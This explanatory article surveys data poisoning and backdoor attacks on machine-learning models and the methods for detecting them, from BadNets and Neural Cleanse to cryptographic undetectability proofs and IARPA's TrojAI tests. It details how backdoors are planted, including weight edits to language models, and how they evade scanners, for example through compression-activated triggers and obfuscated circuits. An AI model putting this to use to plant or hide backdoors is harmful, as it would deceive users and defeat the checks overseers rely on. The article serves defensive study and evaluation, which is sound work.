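# Red Teaming and Detection Competitions for Data Poisoning in Machine Learning

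## Data poisoning and what it means to detect it

Data poisoning means deliberately changing or adding training data so that the resulting machine learning model misbehaves. The model's behavior depends on a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, rather than on rules written out by a programmer. A training procedure adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples, so anyone who can alter the examples can alter the model without touching its code.

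Attackers have many opportunities to poison data because developers take so much of it from strangers. In the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out that ordinary computer security keeps outsiders away from a system, while people who build datasets let outsiders supply the data. Some public datasets are just lists of web addresses. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on such a list and replace their content.

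Governments and companies look for poisoning in two main ways. Some authorize a team to attack a training pipeline to see whether poisoning would succeed and whether anyone would notice. Others run competitions in which many teams receive the same mix of poisoned and clean models and try to tell them apart. In both cases, the testers planted the poison themselves, so they can check whether a method finds it. It is much harder to establish whether the same method would find a real attacker's poison.

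### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is to make a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning, while others call it indiscriminate poisoning. Goldblum and colleagues give the example of an attack on SpamBayes, an email filter. The attacker fills spam messages with words from legitimate email, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to reject legitimate email. According to NIST, developers can usually detect this kind of poisoning by monitoring standard measures such as accuracy.

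In targeted poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model get a few chosen inputs wrong and everything else right. One such attack, Venomave, makes a speech recogniser misrecognise a particular digit spoken by a particular person. The attacker does not need to tamper with the recording, because the model has already learned the error from the poisoned training data. In "clean-label" versions of targeted poisoning, the poisoned examples carry labels that a human reviewer would accept.

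A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input. The attacker has to plant the behaviour and later present the trigger to the model in use. A trigger can be an artificial mark or something from ordinary life. IARPA's *TrojAI*, a page on the US intelligence community's research agency's backdoor programme, gives the hypothetical example of a system that classifies people in images as soldiers or civilians, with a backdoor that makes it treat anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. The trigger has to be rare in normal use, or users will notice the errors. Researchers have written far more about defending against backdoors than against other kinds of poisoning, and there are contests for detecting them.

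### A stop sign with a yellow square

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) poisoned the training data of a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied some of the training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, changed the label to "speed limit" and added the copies to the training set. Then they trained the network, and the training procedure treated the square like any other pattern that helped to predict the labels. The yellow square is called the trigger. The target behaviour is what the attacker wants the model to do when the trigger is present, which here is to classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

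The result of an attack is measured by clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR). Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour. In symbols, if f is the model, T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, and t is the attacker's chosen answer, the ASR is the fraction of test inputs x for which f(T(x)) = t.

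An honestly trained network averaged 90.0% clean accuracy across the classes, while the backdoored one averaged 89.3%, with an ASR of 90.3%. When Gu and colleagues used a small picture of a flower as the trigger instead, clean accuracy was 90.2%, slightly above that of the honestly trained network, and the ASR was 93.7%. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

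A customer who receives such a network will usually test it on held-out images. None of those images has a yellow square on it, so the backdoor is never triggered and the score looks normal. Testing on more images of the same sort would not help, because the customer would have to guess the trigger, and perhaps also its position and the kind of sign it works on.

Average accuracy hides some of the backdoor's effects. With the yellow-square backdoor, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, while accuracy on warning signs rose. But to notice this, the customer would need to compare the network with the same network trained without the backdoor, and a drop of five points could have many causes other than a backdoor.

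### Poisoned data and edited weights

Poisoned data is only one way to plant a backdoor. Gu and colleagues assumed a dishonest contractor who could also set the network's parameters by hand. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes BadEdit, which plants a backdoor in a language model by editing selected weights. It needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its ASR is often close to 100%. An attacker can also hide a backdoor in the network's architecture, the plan of how its layers connect, though a buyer can check that plan against published designs.

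Poisoning data requires getting material into a place where the developer will collect it, while editing weights requires access to the model itself. Both attacks leave the backdoor in the model's weights, so someone scanning the finished model may find either kind but usually cannot tell which attack produced it.

A single backdoor can come partly from poisoned data and partly from edited weights. In a further experiment, Gu and colleagues took a network they had backdoored with poisoned data, picked out the neurons that responded to the trigger, and multiplied the weights feeding those neurons by 20. They then retrained the last layers on clean images of Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network classified 61.6% of triggered images correctly without the multiplication and 45.1% with it.

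So a scanner that finds backdoors has not necessarily found data poisoning, and it may miss poisoning that installs no trigger, such as the attacks on the spam filter and the speech recogniser.

### Where a defender can look

One place to look for poisoning is the training data, because poisoned examples often differ measurably from the rest. In Activation Clustering, for instance, the defender runs the training examples through the network, records its internal activity and looks for a group of examples whose activity differs from the others. NIST reports that such methods work better when poison makes up a relatively large part of the data and worse against stealthy attacks. The defender needs the dataset and, for Activation Clustering, a model trained on it, so in practice the defender is usually the developer.

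Even having the dataset may not be enough to detect poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) describes who controls what in different training arrangements. If a customer supplies the data and a contractor does all the training, the customer's copy can be clean while the contractor trains on something else. A developer who downloads a ready-made model and fine-tunes it (trains it a little further on a smaller dataset) can search the smaller dataset, but often not the data used to train the original model.

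The finished model is the second place to look. The defender needs its weights, or at least the ability to send it inputs and read its answers, and some methods also need clean examples or known clean models for comparison. The defender does not need the original training data, which is why Reese and colleagues concentrated on finished models. Many organisations buy or download models whose training they never saw, and IARPA adds that the vast public datasets used to train much of modern AI are impractical to secure or monitor.

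A defender can also check inputs while the model is in use. A method called STRIP blends each incoming image with other images and looks at how the predictions change. Predictions for an ordinary image vary with the blend, but a trigger tends to override everything else in the picture, so the predictions stay unusually steady. The defender must be able to intercept inputs between the users and the model, and each input takes some extra computation. The advantage of this approach is that the attacker must eventually show the trigger to use the backdoor. But by then the attack is under way, and months without an alarm may mean only that nobody has used the backdoor yet.

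### Could it happen, did it happen, and who did it

Detecting poisoning can mean finding out whether someone could poison a given training pipeline, whether a particular model is poisoned, or who poisoned it. Evidence on one of these questions can be nearly useless for answering the others.

A red team is a group authorised to attack a system to test it. The blue team defends the system or searches for what the red team planted. If a red team slips poisoned examples into a pipeline and the resulting model misbehaves, the test shows that an attacker could poison the model this way, but not that anyone else has done so. If the red team fails, the organisation learns only that this team did not succeed with the time and access it had.

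Detection competitions mainly address whether a given model is poisoned. Even a correct verdict covers only that model, and the next training run may draw on the same unguarded sources. (Usage is not tidy here. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up an "AI Red Team" to test models before deployment, which sounds closer to inspecting a product than to attacking a pipeline.)

Neither kind of exercise does much to identify the attacker. The closest technical tool is what NIST calls poison forensics, which traces a model's misbehavior back to the training examples that caused it. It works only after someone has detected the attack, and only if the training data still exists. To find out who poisoned the data, investigators still need access logs, account records and the other usual evidence in a security inquiry.

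### Scores and false alarms

A detector is a program that scores how likely a model or a training example is to be poisoned. The user picks a threshold and treats everything that scores above it as suspect. Lowering the threshold raises both the true positive rate, which is the share of poisoned items the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean items it wrongly flags.

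To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, evaluators plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold and measure the area under the curve. This area, called ROC-AUC, is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two poisoned models score 0.9 and 0.4 and three clean ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The poisoned model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a poisoned and a clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

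ROC-AUC measures how well a detector ranks poisoned models above clean ones, regardless of whether its scores make sense as probabilities. TrojAI's organisers switched to it partly for that reason, after teams had spent much of their effort adjusting the confidence of their detectors. But two detectors with the same ROC-AUC can perform very differently at low false positive rates. A detector that ranks 90% of poisoned models above every clean model and scatters the other 10% at random among the clean ones has a ROC-AUC of 0.95, and it can catch 90% of poisoned models with no false positives. A detector that ranks every poisoned model above 95% of the clean models but below the other 5% also has a ROC-AUC of 0.95, but it catches nothing until its user accepts a false positive rate of 5%.

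That matters because poisoned models may be rare. Take 100,000 models of which 100 are poisoned, a rate made up for the sake of the sum, and a detector that catches 95% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. It raises 95 true alarms. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, which makes 4,995 false alarms. Of 5,090 alarms in all, fewer than 2% are right. In general, if π is the share of models that are poisoned, the share of alarms that are right is

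π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. On a test set that is half poisoned, the same detector would be right in 95% of its alarms. About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI's evaluators built contained trojans. That is a sensible way to design a test, since it yields plenty of examples of both kinds, but it says nothing about how often an alarm would be right in a collection where poison is scarce.

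In the example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one clean model in a thousand, for at least half the alarms to be correct. Few tests are large enough to confirm a rate that low. TrojAI's largest single test set held 504 models. If half of those were clean and a detector flagged none of them, its true false positive rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

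A detector with many false alarms can still be useful. In the example, it narrows 100,000 models to 5,090 and misses only five poisoned ones. A slower, more resource-intensive check could then examine those 5,090. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about a quarter of the models flagged by both would be poisoned. Independence is a strong assumption, however. Reese and colleagues report that false positives were "a major issue" throughout their programme, and that many came from networks that simply misclassified certain inputs. Some clean models also contain natural trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses learned from ordinary data without any attacker. Such flaws may well set off both detectors.

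## How detectors examine a trained model, and the theoretical limits

Most detectors look for a side effect of a backdoor, since the defender does not know the trigger. The side effect may be a small patch that makes a classifier give the same answer for every image, a neuron with too much influence, or weights that differ from those of clean models. Researchers first developed these methods for image classifiers, and many competition entries build on them.

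### Searching for the trigger

In trigger inversion, the defender searches for an input pattern that would activate a backdoor and judges the model by what the search finds. The best-known such method is Neural Cleanse, from 2019. Making a clean model label every picture an aeroplane normally requires changing a large part of each picture. In a backdoored model, a small patch can be enough because the attacker trained the model to respond to it.

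The defender starts with some clean images and one class, k, and looks for a mask m and a pattern p. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image at that point. The altered image is

T(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, write the search as

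minimise ‖m ⊙ p‖₁ subject to f(T(x)) = k for every clean image x.

‖m ⊙ p‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of m ⊙ p, so it is small when the trigger covers few pixels or covers them faintly. In practice, the program minimises the model's error in answering k plus a penalty for the size of the trigger. It uses the same gradual adjustment that trains a network, but changes the mask and the pattern while the weights stay fixed. Pandey and Ye ran 1,000 steps per class. The defender has to repeat the search for every class, so a model with 1,000 classes takes a million steps at that setting.

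The defender then checks whether any of the recovered triggers, one per class, is unusually small. Suppose the mask sizes for a ten-class model are 98, 102, 95, 110, 105, 100, 97, 103, 108 and 20. The median is 101. The distances from the median are 3, 1, 6, 9, 4, 1, 4, 2, 7 and 81, and their median, known as the median absolute deviation, is 4. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation and gives about 5.93. The last class lies 81 below the median, so its anomaly index is 81 divided by 5.93, or about 13.7, which is well above the usual threshold of 2.

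Medians are useful here because one extreme value barely changes them. The ordinary standard deviation of the same ten sizes is about 25, mostly because of the 20. The last class would be only three of those standard deviations from the mean.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) overstates the evidence when it describes a model with an index above 2 as more than 95% likely to contain a backdoor. The 95% comes from the normal distribution, where about 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean. That 5% is how often a clean class would look this odd, but the chance that an odd-looking model is poisoned also depends on how common poisoned models are. Testing every class makes a false alarm more likely. If the sizes for clean classes were independent and normally distributed, each would have a 2.3% chance of falling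 more than two standard deviations below the mean. A clean model would then have about a 21% chance of raising a false alarm with ten classes, and about a 63% chance with 43.

Neural Cleanse needs the model's weights and some clean images, but no reference models. Its assumptions about the trigger are stricter. In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) list large triggers among the things it cannot handle. This makes sense because a faint pattern spread over the whole image may not be unusually small. Neural Cleanse also fails on "all-to-all" backdoors. Gu and colleagues built one in which the trigger makes a digit recogniser answer 1 for a 0, 2 for a 1 and so on. No single class receives all the triggered images, so the real trigger does not solve any of the ten searches.

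The index does not work for models with only two classes. The median of two sizes is halfway between them, so both lie the same distance from it, and that distance is also the median absolute deviation. The index is therefore always 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, whatever the sizes are.

A backdoor that works only on stop signs causes a similar problem. The defender would have to search separately for each pair of a true class and a target class. For a benchmark with 43 kinds of traffic sign, that means 1,806 searches instead of 43.

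The search can go wrong even when the trigger is of the kind it was designed to find. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes a case where Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern that worked almost perfectly for a class nobody had poisoned. In another case, the recovered trigger for the class "airplane" resembled an airplane. The search can also settle on a poor solution and miss a simple patch.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

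ABS (artificial brain stimulation) starts with individual neurons, on the assumption that a backdoor often relies on a few neurons that respond strongly to the trigger, like those Gu and colleagues identified in their traffic-sign network.

The defender feeds in a clean image, chooses a neuron and raises its output step by step while holding the other neurons in that layer at their normal values. At each step, the later layers compute a score for every class. If raising the neuron's output makes the same class score highest on many different images, the neuron is suspect.

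Clean networks can have such neurons too. For example, a neuron that responds to wings may well push the output towards "aeroplane". So the defender next searches for a small input pattern that raises the suspect neuron's output, and adds that pattern to clean images. ABS flags the model if it then assigns most of these images to the suspect class.

ABS needs the weights and a few clean images, but no reference models. It can miss a backdoor spread across many neurons if none of them changes the model's prediction on its own. Its second step is also a form of trigger inversion, so it works only when a search can recover a pattern that has the same effect as the trigger.

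### Training a detector on other models

A defender can instead train many models, poison some to give them backdoors, and teach a second program to tell the two groups apart. Xu and colleagues call their version Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD). They train these "shadow models" for the same task as the suspect model. The shadow models can be much less accurate than the suspect model, so a small clean dataset is enough to train them. Xu and colleagues used a dataset 2% the size of the suspect model's training data.

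Next, they send each shadow model the same few inputs, called queries, and join its answers into one list of numbers. Ten queries to a ten-class model give 100 confidence scores. They then train a classifier on these lists to identify which models have backdoors. Because the defender owns the shadow models, the training procedure can adjust the queries along with the classifier until the answers separate backdoored models from clean ones well. The suspect model only has to answer the finished queries, so its weights can stay secret.

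MNTD averaged a ROC-AUC of 97% with ten queries across image, speech, tabular and text tasks. Xu and colleagues also tested it against an attacker who knew the whole system, including the classifier's parameters. They countered this attacker by choosing part of the detector at random when it ran and retuning the rest, which kept the ROC-AUC at around 90%.

Xu and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe MNTD as making no assumptions about the attacker's strategy, because the defender still chooses the range of triggers for the poisoned shadow models, and the classifier learns what a backdoor looks like from those models. They report good results on some kinds of attack left out of training, but they chose those attacks too. They also tried training the classifier on clean models alone and flagging any model that looked different, which worked well only some of the time.

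Most of the computation goes into training the shadow models. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting the Unseen*, count 256 of them for MNTD and use 20 in their own method, BPROM. They shrink images from an unrelated dataset, surround each with an adjustable border, and tune the border until the suspect model classifies the new images as well as it can. They argue that a backdoored model is harder to adapt to the new task because its target class shares a boundary with every other class. On one image dataset, they report a ROC-AUC of 1.0 against two common attacks, compared with 0.92 and 0.955 for MNTD. These are the developers' own results, and the suspect models came from standard attack software.

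### Reading the weights

Weight analysis means looking for signs of poisoning in a model's parameters without running the model on any input. The defender again needs reference models known to be clean or poisoned, and this time also needs the suspect model's weights. The defender doesn't need clean images or a guess about the trigger's shape.

Comparing the weights of clean and poisoned models position by position is unreliable because the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing connections, leaves the network computing the same function. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1,000 possible orders. The weight in row 7, column 12 of one model therefore need not correspond to the weight in the same position in another.

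Defenders avoid this problem by using quantities that do not depend on the order of the neurons. The simplest are statistics for each layer, such as the mean, variance and maximum of its weights. Defenders can also use eigenvalues, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches space in different directions. For a layer's weight matrix W, the eigenvalues of W multiplied by its transpose stay the same when the neurons are reordered.

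A cruder method is to sort all the numbers in each tensor (the array that holds a layer's weights). Weights of 0.2, −1.1 and 0.7 in one model and 0.7, 0.2 and −1.1 in another both become −1.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Sorting removes the information about which neuron connects to which but keeps the distribution of the weights. If planting the backdoor made a few weights unusually large, those weights end up at the same end of the list in every model.

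The last step can be a linear classifier. It multiplies each feature φⱼ by a coefficient aⱼ and adds the results to a constant b:

score = b + a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + …

Training sets the coefficients so that poisoned reference models score high and clean ones low. With millions of sorted weights and a few hundred reference models, some set of coefficients will almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. So the defender has to reduce the number of features or penalise large coefficients, and then test the classifier on models it was not trained on.

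Even that test can mislead if, for example, the people who built the reference models trained the poisoned ones slightly longer. Longer training can make weights larger, so the classifier may learn to detect the extra training. It would then do well on new models from the same builders but badly on a real attacker's. MNTD has the same weakness, though its classifier uses the models' outputs rather than their weights. These methods suit competitions well, because organisers often provide labelled reference models made in the same way as the test models. A company checking a downloaded model has to make its own reference models and guess how the attacker worked.

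### How well the tests carry over

Developers mostly test backdoor defences on small datasets. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), short for "systematization of knowledge", reviews 183 papers on these defences, nearly all from nine leading conferences. Over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Only about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the defence and tries to evade it, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

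Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own, with 15 defences, five attacks, four network architectures and three image datasets. The successful runs alone took over 170 days of computing. Most of the experiments measured whether a defence could stop a backdoor from working, not whether it could detect one. Many of the defences did well on MNIST, but on ImageNet-1K only Metasift, which works on the data before training, kept the attack success rate near zero without ruining the model's accuracy.

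In a smaller test of detection, Abad and colleagues poisoned ten models and tried to identify them with the detectors Neural Cleanse, Unicorn and BAN. The detectors caught successful BadNets attacks, which Gu and colleagues introduced, across different architectures. They missed successful Narcissus attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. Ten models are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely, since catching nine of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56% to over 99%.

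All of these experiments used the defences' default settings, and Abad and colleagues acknowledge that this probably made several defences look worse than they could be. But somebody scanning an unfamiliar model may have to use the defaults, because they have no poisoned copy of the model to tune on. In a separate check, ten repeats of the same experiment gave widely varying attack success rates for more than half of the defences.

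Compressing a model can also interfere with a detector. Companies often quantise models before using them, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory and time. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values. If the largest weight in a layer is 1.27, the usual 8-bit scheme rounds every weight to the nearest 0.01, so 0.437 becomes 0.44. With 4 bits, the rounding steps are about 0.18 wide, and the same weight becomes 0.36.

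Pandey and Ye planted a backdoor in each of two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on German traffic signs. They poisoned 10% of the training images, using a white 3×3-pixel square as the trigger. They then ran five defences on each network at full precision, 8 bits and 4 bits. At 8 bits, every defence failed on both networks, while the backdoors' attack success rates stayed at their full-precision levels of 99.8% and 99.4%.

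| Version of the model | Neural Cleanse | Other four defences | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | Caught both | Missed both | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 8-bit | Missed both | Missed both | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 4-bit | Caught traffic signs only | Missed both | 91.0% | 99.3% |

So compression defeated only one detector, on two models. The other four had already failed at full precision. Pandey and Ye attribute those failures to using standard settings, but their protocol may also explain them. As they describe it, each defence received the model and a clean dataset. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned examples in the training data, while STRIP looks for triggered inputs. If these three had only clean images to examine, there was nothing for them to find.

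Neural Cleanse's failure at 8 bits is also odd. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the target class had a trigger size of 215.6 against a median of 282.1, an anomaly index of about 2.9. At 8 bits, the size was 27.9 for every class. Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding the weights created flat regions that gave the search no direction to follow. But the 8-bit networks were as accurate as the originals, and Neural Cleanse still worked on the traffic-sign network at 4 bits, where the rounding is much coarser. Pandey and Ye simulated the 4-bit versions by rounding the weights and then calculating at full precision, whereas they ran the 8-bit versions on real 8-bit software. This software, rather than the lost precision, probably broke the search. If so, a defender could convert the weights back to floating-point numbers before scanning.

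*Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021) tests backdoors designed to stay dormant at full precision and become active when someone compresses the model. Neural Cleanse flagged the compressed models in four combinations of dataset and architecture, but passed the full-precision versions as clean when the search was stable. Pandey and Ye advise scanning before compression, which would miss this kind of backdoor. They also recommend testing the version that will be used, so a cautious company would scan the model both before and after compression.

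### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors may fix many of these failures, but cryptography gives reasons to think that some backdoors will remain undetectable. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a contractor to train a model for approving loans. The contractor keeps a secret key, which lets them get any application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested.

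Formally, the dishonest training procedure produces a model and a key. Given the key and an input x, a second procedure finds a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the dishonest procedure's models from honestly trained ones. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that measures the size of the problem. For any such test A, the difference

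| Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags an honest model] |

must shrink faster than 1/n^c for every constant c. A test that flags both kinds of model equally often is useless, however often it happens to be right.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a model produced by any training procedure, and that a defender who can only send inputs to the model and read the answers cannot detect it. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography requires the same assumption.

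The construction uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The trainer adds a signature checker to the model and treats part of each input as the message and part as the signature. When the signature is valid for the message, the checker overrides the model's normal answer. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, even by reading its code. Seeing other people's triggered inputs does not make it easier to find new ones. But someone who reads the code might notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide.

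Their stronger result covers defenders who can inspect all the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple networks. One kind has a single hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)).

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries in gᵢ and x. The numbers in gᵢ are random and stay fixed, while training sets the output weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer uses the right data and algorithm but draws the gᵢ from a doctored source of random numbers. Adding the secret key to x then shifts the inside of every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses the sign of each cosine and of the sum, so the answer flips.

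To spot this backdoor, the defender would have to tell the doctored numbers from ordinary random ones. Doing that efficiently would mean solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. For a second kind of network, which uses a more common type of neuron called a ReLU, the proof assumes it is hard to find a hidden, fully connected group in a random graph, a set of points joined by random links.

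The cosine backdoor exposes its key to anyone who sees an input before and after activation, because subtracting one from the other gives the key. Also, modern networks usually start from random weights and train all of them, so a pattern hidden in the starting values might not survive training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept and leave open whether the pattern would survive.

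Some defences can protect a model without detecting whether it has a backdoor. One is to run the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. This neutralises the backdoor if the noise is larger than the attacker's change to the input, but an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change.

### A game between attacker and defender

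The defender has a better chance after seeing the input that may contain the trigger. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this situation as a game. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from a class F that both sides know. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from D. The attacker must then choose a second function f* from F that gives a different answer from f at x* but differs from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.

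The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which. The defender can fully inspect the function they receive but does not see the other one.

The trigger has to be random. If the attacker could choose it, or choose f after seeing it, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles, and the defender would have no basis for telling them apart.

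With unlimited computing time, the defender's chances depend on ε and on how flexible the class F is. The measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, d, the largest number of points that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but cannot do this for any four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Christiano and colleagues prove that the defender's best probability of winning is

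max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) means dε up to a constant factor. The defender can therefore do well when ε is much smaller than 1/d. In a very flexible class, the attacker can change the answer at one point and still have a perfectly ordinary member of the class.

The defender wins by relearning the function from a small sample. The defender uses the suspect function to label about 1/(5ε) random inputs, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the output at the suspicious input. The chance that the sample contains any altered input is at most one in five. The defender repeats this many times with fresh samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output.

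The proof bounds the chance of error at about 15dε, where d is the VC dimension of the class of models and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the bound is 1.5%. For a class of neural networks with a VC dimension of ten million, the backdoor would have to affect fewer than one input in 300 million for the bound to fall below 50%, the error rate of random guessing. The exact strategy also takes exponential time.

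A practical defender needs a faster method. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever the class of functions can be learned quickly from examples. But for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits, they prove that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. The proof assumes that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Such obfuscation scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of similar size that do the same thing. The attacker takes a circuit that produces random-looking answers, reverses its answer at the trigger, and scrambles the result.

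Defending some functions takes surprisingly little computation. A decision tree reaches an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. Christiano and colleagues show that, when all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the questions used for an input and reject it if there are too many. An endpoint reached after k questions covers a share 1/2^k of all inputs. Suppose the backdoor affects at most one input in 2^40. Then the trigger must take at least 20 questions in either the original or the altered tree, because otherwise the two trees would give different answers on too many inputs. If the original tree has 1,000 endpoints, a random trigger has less than a 0.1% chance of taking that many questions in it, so the long path is almost certainly in the altered tree.

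### When the attacker controls only the data

These impossibility results require an attacker with more power than a data poisoner has. In the cosine network, the dishonest trainer leaves the data alone and tampers with the random numbers. A data poisoner can change only the data, while the developer runs the training and draws the random numbers honestly. The proof therefore does not show that poisoned data can produce an undetectable backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that it usually cannot, because methods such as Spectral Signatures can detect traces of the poisoned examples, but they base this on existing defences and do not prove it.

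A real attacker also does not need to meet such a high standard, because a backdoor that is detectable in theory can still escape every detector in use. The Narcissus attacks used no cryptography and still got past the methods that Abad and colleagues tested.

The game by Christiano and colleagues lets the attacker choose any f* in the class, whereas a data poisoner can only reach functions that training produces from the altered data. A defence that beats every possible f* would also beat those, if the other rules of the game hold. Those rules often don't hold in practice, because real attackers choose their triggers and competition entrants usually have to judge a model without seeing a triggered input. The impossibility result is harder to apply to data poisoning. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their scrambled circuit, but find it much more plausible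 that a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense. They also note that their defender could easily find the trigger if it had the original key used to build the circuit, and suggest that access to the training data might give a similar advantage.

A developer who still has the training data can limit the effect of poisoning without finding the poisoned examples. One strategy, taken from earlier work on data poisoning, is repeated learning and voting. In a simple version, the developer splits the training set into 1,000 separate parts, trains a model on each and uses the answer that gets the most votes. An attacker who has added 100 poisoned examples can influence at most 100 models, so the attack cannot change any result where the winning answer leads by more than 200 votes. The drawback is that the developer has to train 1,000 models, each on a thousandth of the data.

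## The US TrojAI programme's sealed tests of detectors

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their detectors on models they had poisoned themselves. In TrojAI, one group built and poisoned the models, and other groups wrote the detectors. IARPA briefed possible bidders in February 2019 and invited proposals that May, and work began in 2020. According to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), the agency originally planned a two-year programme. In 2022 it extended the programme to cover more kinds of model and the removal of backdoors. The final report appeared in January 2026.

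*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) puts the search for poisoned examples in a dataset outside the programme's initial scope and mentions only "limited exploration" of it. TrojAI's scores are for finished models, so they don't measure how well anyone can search training data.

ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), Peraton and SRI International led the research teams. NIST ran the tests, with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. The research teams wrote the final report's chapters on their own detectors, while the evaluators wrote the chapters on test design and on where the detectors failed. The two sets of chapters sometimes give different impressions.

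### How the sealed tests worked

For each round, the evaluators built clean and poisoned models and split them into three sets. They published the training set with its labels so that teams could develop detectors on it. They kept the test set hidden and used it for the official scores. A team could submit about every 12 hours, so it could in principle tune its detector to the test set by repeatedly making small changes and checking whether the score rose. The evaluators kept the holdout set hidden as well and used it to check for this kind of tuning.

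Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file that holds a program and all the software it needs, and sent it to NIST through Google Drive. NIST's system checked for new files about every ten minutes. It copied each container to a virtual machine, cut off network access and ran the detector on the hidden models. The evaluators did not send the test models to the teams, because researchers could then have examined suspicious models by hand, and the programme wanted software that works without its developers.

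Teams could not see the test models, but NIST made them with the same process as that round's training and holdout models. This favoured detectors that learn from reference models. Over time, the evaluators reduced this advantage by publishing fewer training models, from 1,000 in the first round, in June 2020, to 12 in the language-model round of April 2024. In some cases, a team got just one clean model and one poisoned one.

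Anyone could download the training sets and submit a detector to the public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues say they had hoped for more participation from outside researchers.

### What the evaluators planted

The first rounds used image classifiers. The evaluators placed traffic signs on street photographs, added a coloured polygon to some of the images and changed the labels of those images. Some later triggers worked only on one kind of sign, in one part of the image or in one colour. The evaluators also put polygons on other signs and kept the correct labels, so that the model had to learn the whole condition. Other triggers changed the colours of the entire picture, like an Instagram filter. A model could contain up to four triggers.

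Two later rounds used object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. A trigger could change a label, or move or delete a box. In one example, the model finds every zebra in a photograph except the one with a patch on it.

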